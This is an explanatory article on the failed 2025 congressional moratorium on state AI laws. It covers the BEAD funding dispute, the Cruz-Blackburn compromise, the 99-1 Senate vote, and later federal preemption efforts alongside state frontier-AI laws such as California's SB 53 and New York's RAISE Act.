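The Commerce Department had already committed the BEAD program's $42.45 billion to states and territories, but they still needed federal approval to spend it on building networks. The June 5 text let the department "deobligate", or take back, grants from a state that broke the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025).

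Cruz's office said the new money was optional. A state that declined it could enforce its AI laws and keep its existing grant. But his office accepted that a state that took the new money could lose BEAD funding if it then broke the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported.

That was a poor bargain for a state that wanted to keep any of its AI laws. If the funds were split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, each would gain about $9 million in new money and risk about $758 million in existing grants, or about 85 times as much.

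Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that states could refuse the new money. She argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could allot it to every state by formula, then reject the broadband plan of any state that didn't include it. Whether Lutnick would have done this is unknown, but states did need his department's approval for their plans.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, also thought the text reached too far. In a June 26 memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, they concluded that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. They also pointed out that it said states covered by the moratorium may not "enforce" AI laws, without making the loss of grants the only penalty. An AI company could therefore have used the moratorium as a defense when a state sued it, or asked a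 federal court to block the state's law. Arnold and Bullock said both problems remained in the June 30 text, three days after the parliamentarian's second ruling.

The link to broadband satisfied the parliamentarian but lost Cruz support. Axios (2025) reported that it "backfired" because advocacy groups could now warn that states might lose their internet grants. Even senators with little interest in AI had reason to worry about their states losing that money.

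### Who wanted the clause and who opposed it

The moratorium was the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it. So did the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation, and conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth. Their statements, which Cruz's staff collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, mostly repeated the arguments about a patchwork of state laws and competition with China.

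The opposition included many Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the clause. So did 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators. Two think tanks, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, also opposed it.

Most members of the House Freedom Caucus had voted for the House bill containing the moratorium. In June, the caucus sent Republican senators a memo saying that the federal government should not stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The office of Sen. Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, quoted the memo approvingly.

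Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that four Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn, had openly opposed the provision from the start. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if all 47 Democrats voted to remove the clause, they needed four Republicans to reach 51. With only three, the vote would have been 50-50, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. Winning over Blackburn might therefore have been enough to save the moratorium.

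### The Cruz-Blackburn compromise

Cruz and Blackburn agreed on the last weekend of June to cut the pause from ten years to five and add exceptions for the laws Blackburn cared about most.

| Version | Length | States covered | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | Ten years | All | Laws with criminal penalties, laws that promote AI and, on the likely intended reading, general laws |
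| Cruz, June | Ten years | Those that took the new BEAD money, according to Cruz | General laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Cruz-Blackburn | Five years | As in Cruz's June text | General laws, with child safety and artists' likenesses named as examples, if they did not burden AI unduly |

The amendment exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety, sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". It did not say how heavy a burden had to be to count as undue.

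The exemption would probably have covered the rule against copying a singer's voice in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, but AI developers could have argued that the act's rule on voice-cloning tools imposed a disproportionate burden. A state law written specifically to protect children from AI chatbots would have been less likely to qualify, since it is not generally applicable.

Cantwell made a similar case in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Some of her examples were strong, such as state laws requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is not human. Her claim that the deal would override state laws on automatic dialing, including a 1981 Arkansas law, was weaker. She said the dialers count as AI, but under the House bill's definitions, a machine that simply works through a list of phone numbers probably would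 not.

She also said parents suing social media companies would have to prove that the laws they relied on did not burden AI unduly. The pause restricted states and localities, so it is unclear whether it would have applied to private lawsuits. But the exceptions mentioned "a body of common law", meaning judge-made law, which people usually invoke in private suits. That suggests the drafters thought the pause might otherwise reach some of those suits.

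The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned of many lawsuits over what counted as a burden. Courts in different states could have ruled differently, leaving companies with another set of rules that varied by state.

### Why Blackburn withdrew

Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, June 30, less than a day after making it. In a statement reproduced by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

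On the Senate floor, she listed bills on online privacy and digital imitation that Congress had failed to pass. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said.

Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He blamed "outside interests", naming China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the Republican governors.

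### The 99-1 vote

Blackburn joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican, to offer an amendment removing the whole AI section. It came up during the vote-a-rama, the long run of votes on amendments at the end of a reconciliation debate. Senators had been voting since about 9:30 Monday morning and reached this amendment after 4 a.m. Tuesday, July 1.

The Senate adopted the amendment to remove the clause by 99 votes to 1. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists this as record vote 363. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep the AI provision.

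Cruz proposed adopting the amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call, according to Axios (2025).

Far fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to remove the clause. Cruz, who had written the provision, still supported the idea but voted to remove it. Mike Rounds and Bernie Moreno, who had both defended the moratorium in June, must also have voted to remove it, since Tillis cast the only no vote. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz probably expected to lose. A close defeat would have put his allies on record against their own governors for no gain.

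Opponents also thought the result had been in doubt. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

Some senators who wanted the clause removed did not reject preemption in principle. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass preemptive protections of its own before blocking state laws, and Cantwell said the vote would let senators work on a national AI framework.

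Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill 51-50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's text 218-214 on July 3, with two Republicans and all the Democrats opposed, according to Inside Privacy. The bill Trump signed on July 4 contained no AI moratorium.

### Later attempts at preemption

Brett Guthrie, whose committee had written the original clause, said after the Senate vote that "we're still gonna work it". In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which members are reluctant to oppose. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described them as "again shopping" the idea. The final bill did not include preemption.

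On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not used for building networks, a condition that resembled Cruz's.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or pressure the state through grants. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument after the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

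The White House followed in March 2026 with a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

By then Colorado had already replaced its AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a new law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped many of the original's safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have influenced the change, although Polis had wanted to revise the act before they were filed.

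In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, released a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have preempted some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 clause, it also contained federal rules. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would have had to disclose information about their models and report serious safety incidents. The draft also protected whistleblowers and provided for independent organizations to check developers' compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

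On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. Erin Houchin, the Republican who had managed the rule for the 2025 budget bill, was one of the bill's six sponsors.

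Trahan went further on November 19, 2026, when she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may be stricter. That would be much less useful to a company seeking one national rule, because the company would still have to comply with the strictest states' laws.

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by the end of November 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* that the House had not taken up any of them by mid-September. All unpassed bills will expire in January 2027, when a new Congress begins and Democrats take control of the House. The FRONTIER Act's supporters will then have to reintroduce it, and Trahan's version is likely to have more influence than it would have had under Republican leaders.

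### State laws the House clause would probably have blocked

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI developers since the Senate removed the moratorium.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises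 the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The House clause would probably have made the main duties in all three laws unenforceable until July 2035. Like Colorado's original AI Act, these laws single out AI for reporting and documentation duties. California and New York enforce those duties through civil penalties, so the clause's criminal exemption would not have protected them. It also would not have protected any Illinois duty without a criminal penalty.

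California might have saved part of its law by arguing that protecting whistleblowers regulates employers rather than AI models. It could also have argued that a model a company uses only internally had not "entered into interstate commerce", which the House text required for the moratorium to apply. That argument would have protected few of the law's requirements, because the companies the law covers sell their main models nationwide.

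If the new money was really optional, Cruz's June version would have given these states a choice. California, for example, could have declined its share of the $500 million and enforced SB 53.
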